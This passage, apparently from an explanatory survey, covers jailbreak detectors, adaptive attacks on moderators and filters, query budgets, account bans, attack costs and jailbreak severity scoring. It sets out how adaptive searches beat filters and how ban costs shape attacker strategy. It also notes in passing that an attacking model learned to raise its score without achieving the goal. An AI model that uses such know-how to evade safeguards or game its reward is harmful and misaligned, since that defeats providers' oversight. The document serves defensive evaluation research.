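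Without retraining, the detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Weekly retraining reduced this to 0.3%, the same result as retraining with correct labels for every prompt. In a million prompts that included 1,000 jailbreaks, the provider would miss about three instead of 42, and would flag about 1,000 harmless prompts either way.

The method needs enough labeled data to start with. When the self-trained detector started with labels from only the first week, it could no longer reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, while a detector retrained with correct labels missed 0.2%.

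The harmless prompts came from real conversations, but Piet and colleagues built most of the jailbreaks from templates. They took 76 templates from an archived website, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes at the time, and used them to make 3,000 jailbreaks, each with a different harmful request. A template appeared about 40 times on average. This repetition imitates how jailbreaks spread, but it also gives the detector many chances to recognise a template it has already seen. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector.

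The detector did badly on two automated attack methods that were absent from its training data, catching only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew harmful replies.

For such attacks, the team built a second system, called active monitoring, which tests whether a suspected jailbreak is universal. When a prompt produces a harmful reply, the system replaces the harmful request with ten others in turn, each for a different kind of harm, and sends the new prompts to a small model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

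Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the same unfamiliar attacks. Its false-positive rate was about 1%, ten times the rate at which the team tested the weekly detector. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could add confirmed jailbreaks to the detector's training data.

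## How should attacks and defences be tested when queries can be intercepted?

The setting of a test can decide its result. In Xin and colleagues' experiments, a moderator stopped most of the TAP attacks that worked on Mistral-7B alone, but most worked again when the search used the moderator's verdicts. Bans could change the result once more, but that test had none. Each setting answers a different question:

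| Setting | What a result can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, many queries allowed | How well the model's own training resists | Whether the attack works on a deployed service |
| Moderator added, known jailbreaks | Whether the moderator recognises those prompts | How it copes with an attacker who adapts |
| Moderator added, adaptive attack, no bans | Whether the defence can be broken, and in how many queries | Whether a real account would last that long |
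| Whole service, bans included | What one team achieved at a certain cost | What a more skilled or richer team could do |

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the last two rows.

### The case for large budgets

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that a defence should be tested against attackers who know how it works, adapt to it and have plenty of computing power. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wanted to find out whether defences work at all, not how hard they are to break. Computer security has long tested defences against such attackers. Research on adversarial images showed why when variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences that had looked strong in their inventors' tests.

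The team attacked 12 defences. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, and some filter text as a moderator does. Others rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The budgets were large by the standards of PAIR or TAP. An automated search could send 800 queries per task. Another method used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, in 32 sessions of five attempts for each task. More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. The search succeeded on 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and the competitors attempted, while at least one competitor succeeded on each of them.

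The results for filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro show how misleading a fixed set of attacks can be:

| Filter | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries per successful search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
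| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive search got past it on 71% of tasks. PIGuard also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed.

In the same experiment, PIGuard made the attacker use more queries than the medians show, because the medians leave out failed searches. Each failed search used all 800 queries, so the 29 failures in every 100 tasks would have taken 23,200 queries, or about 330 for each of the 71 successes. No searches failed without a filter. An evaluator who cares only whether PIGuard can be broken would call it a failure, but one who counts queries would give it some credit.

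The test also gave the attacker advantages that a commercial service might not. The attacker could see whether the filter had flagged each attempt and with what confidence, and could keep trying no matter how many attempts were flagged.

Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded 98% and 100% of the time, respectively, but neither defence is a moderator. The team tested the four filters on indirect prompt injections, many of which looked like routine office instructions. A jailbreak may be harder to get past a filter because it usually has to carry a recognisable harmful request. UK AISI's boundary-point attack is more direct evidence that an adaptive jailbreak search can defeat a deployed moderator, although it ran on accounts exempt from bans.

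### The case for counting the attacker's costs

A provider can defend against a jailbreak search by making it too slow, expensive or risky to finish, even if success remains possible. A test without bans doesn't measure how much account enforcement contributes to this defence.

Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on the resources needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if those resources are enormous. They would not count a defence that a cluster of GPUs could overcome in 24 hours. Queries differ from computing power, however, because an attacker can rent more GPUs from any supplier, but only the provider can answer queries to its model, and it can close the accounts that send them.

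The disagreement therefore depends partly on how easily attackers can replace their accounts and whether they can reuse a successful jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, so even a very expensive search for one may be worthwhile. Flags and bans matter more when each new request needs its own search.

Some evaluations already measure the cost of an attack directly. The non-profit FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. Expressing the result in dollars makes it possible to compare very different attacks. For the two models that withstood the testing, the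 result is only a lower limit on the cost.

Time can also serve as a measure of cost. Before Fable 5's launch, government, private and internal teams spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and Anthropic reported that none had found a universal jailbreak. If testers find nothing in T hours, and every hour has the same small chance of a discovery, then with 95% confidence the true rate is no higher than about

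3 / T

per hour. For example, 3,000 hours without a discovery would make a rate above one per 1,000 hours unlikely. But testers' hours are not interchangeable, and a few experts may find in a week what hundreds of beginners would miss.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses a much smaller budget. It gives the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt, which for chemical weapons is 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Bans after repeated flags hardly affect this measure, because the test ends before flags can accumulate. The figures are also a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 50 attempts would break Gemini 4 Neon 95% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra 51% of the time. The real figures would probably be lower, because some requests are much harder than others.

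### Combining defences under a fixed budget

Luo and Han set a fixed query budget to compare combinations of defences, partly to reflect the cost of queries and the risk of detection. Their study, published in September 2026, had four steps:

1. They ran 19 attacks on six undefended models and chose five effective attacks to represent the rest.
2. They tested how much each defence, alone or combined with others of the same kind, worsened answers to ordinary questions, and dropped the worst.
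3. They tested the remaining defences against the five attacks at three stages: checking the prompt, modifying it, and checking the reply.
4. They combined the best defences from different stages and tested them again.

All attacks used the same 100 harmful requests and the same judge, and the attacker could see only the text of the replies. Similar attacks shared a budget of 5 to 80 queries per request, depending on the group. An attack with many variants therefore got fewer tries with each, which kept it from gaining an advantage just by making more attempts.

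No single defence was best on every measure. Luo and Han recommend three combinations for different priorities:

| Priority | Defences | Average cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two input moderators, a safety reminder in the prompt, three output moderators | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds |
| Answer quality | Two input moderators, two output moderators | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
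| Low memory use | Two input moderators | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

The cuts are relative to the success rate without defences, so a cut of 86.7% would lower a success rate of 90% to 12%. Luo and Han measured the cuts on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two old models that most of the attacks could jailbreak. The cuts were similar, between 84.8% and 100%, on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with a different set of 200 harmful requests.

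The two newer models were also tested on 250 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The two larger combinations blocked 7.2% to 8.0% of these, while the pair of input moderators, which had reduced the quality of ordinary answers the most, blocked only 1.2%. The harm a defence does to honest users can therefore look large or small depending on the measure.

Nasr and colleagues would probably not accept these results as evidence of robustness. Luo and Han chose their five attacks on undefended models, and four of the five use templates or prompts prepared in advance. They acknowledge that this selection could miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. Their study is more useful for choosing among defences than for predicting how long one will withstand a determined attacker.

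It also leaves out account enforcement, and its query budget treats flagged and unflagged queries alike. Luo and Han avoided the strongest commercial models partly because providers may apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations, which would make results differ between runs. The attacks had also almost never worked on these models in pilot tests, which left little for a defence to improve. In practice, however, account enforcement may be what stops the same attack.

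### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

A success rate doesn't show how urgently a developer needs to repair a weakness. Researchers who report jailbreaks often disagree with developers about how urgent a fix is. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes from experience that developers listen but contest the severity of a finding and set their own timelines for a fix.

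On June 30, 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- breadth, or how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- ease of weaponization, or how much human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack;
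- discoverability, or how easily someone can obtain the technique.

A technique scores low for ease of weaponization if it needs skilled prompting and many retries, and high if it works on the first or second try. The score therefore depends partly on the number of queries. But the criterion is about human effort, and software can retry a prompt thousands of times without human effort.

In July, Anthropic published a more detailed draft for cybersecurity, with levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak that gives no capability gain is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets an initial level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if a narrow or unreliable technique revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

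The July draft also separates the difficulty of finding a jailbreak from the difficulty of using it. It scores ease of weaponization for an attacker who already has the technique, so a prompt that took 500,000 queries to find but then works every time could score high. The difficulty of the search counts under discoverability, but only until the technique becomes public, when the technique gets the full discoverability score. None of the four axes directly measures how likely a provider is to detect the attack.

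A jailbreak's score can also fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw disclosed in December 2021. Before the disclosure, the jailbreak would have given attackers something no other tool could. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same output would rate CJS-0.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the common scale for software vulnerabilities. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

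### What a report of an attack or defence should state

Readers can compare tests from different settings only if each report includes at least five things:

- the success rate at a fixed query budget per harmful request;
- the number of flagged queries per success;
- the moderator's false-positive rate on matched harmless prompts;
- whether bans were active;
- the total cost, including failed searches.

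The budget has to be per request because a large total can mean few attempts at each one. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. If 200,000 attempts were spread evenly over 7,826 harmful requests, each request would get about 26, well below PAIR's limit of 90.

Apparent successes also need checking. In that study, the testers had each one independently judged again. Nasr and colleagues checked theirs by hand after finding that an attacking model could learn to raise its score without achieving the real goal.

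Flagged queries per success is a better measure for comparing attacks than Q!, which divides by the number of requests, because an attack that stops after one query has a low Q! even if it never succeeds.

The harmless prompts in a test should match the attacks in wording as well as subject. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a benchmark paper from the AI safety group CeSIA, found that some moderators flagged anything written in the style of a jailbreak, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. Some of them also missed plainly worded harmful questions. The moderators Prompt Guard and LLM Guard detected none of these questions in some of the most dangerous categories.

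The benchmark's score doesn't penalise the hot chocolate mistake. Half of the score depends on leaving plain harmless prompts alone, a quarter on detecting plain harmful prompts, and a quarter on detecting harmful prompts in jailbreak style. A moderator that flagged every prompt in jailbreak style and nothing else would score 75%. CeSIA left harmless prompts in jailbreak style out of the score because it considered them ambiguous, but a provider would need to know how often they were flagged to tell whether the moderator was detecting harmful content or just the style.

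A similar problem affects tests of whole models, since a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces an index that measures both how reliably models refuse harmful requests and how well they answer harmless ones.

Testers who can't use real bans can record every flag and calculate afterwards when a ban would have come. This keeps the experiment repeatable, but it may underestimate an adaptive attacker, who would search more cautiously if flags had consequences. A better test would tell the attacker the ban rule in advance and penalise each lost account, much as Clymer and colleagues propose adding time for each ban.

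Two hypothetical attacks show how much this can matter. Both can make up to 50 queries for each of 100 forbidden requests. A query costs one cent, a new account costs $5, and the provider bans an account at its third flag.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 80 | 50 |
| Queries sent | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged queries | 1,200 | 150 |
| Queries per success | 25 | 60 |
| Flagged queries per success | 15 | 3 |
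| Accounts lost if bans are active | 400 | 50 |
| Cost per success without bans | $0.25 | $0.60 |
| Cost per success with bans | $25.25 | $5.60 |

Without bans, attack A succeeds more often than attack B, uses fewer queries and costs less than half as much per success. With bans, it costs more than four times as much per success as B. An attacker with only 30 accounts could be flagged 90 times before running out of accounts, which would allow about six successes with A or 30 with B.

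Which attack is cheaper depends on the price of an account. Attack A costs 35 cents less in queries per success than attack B, but it loses five accounts per success instead of one, so it becomes more expensive overall once an account costs more than about nine cents.
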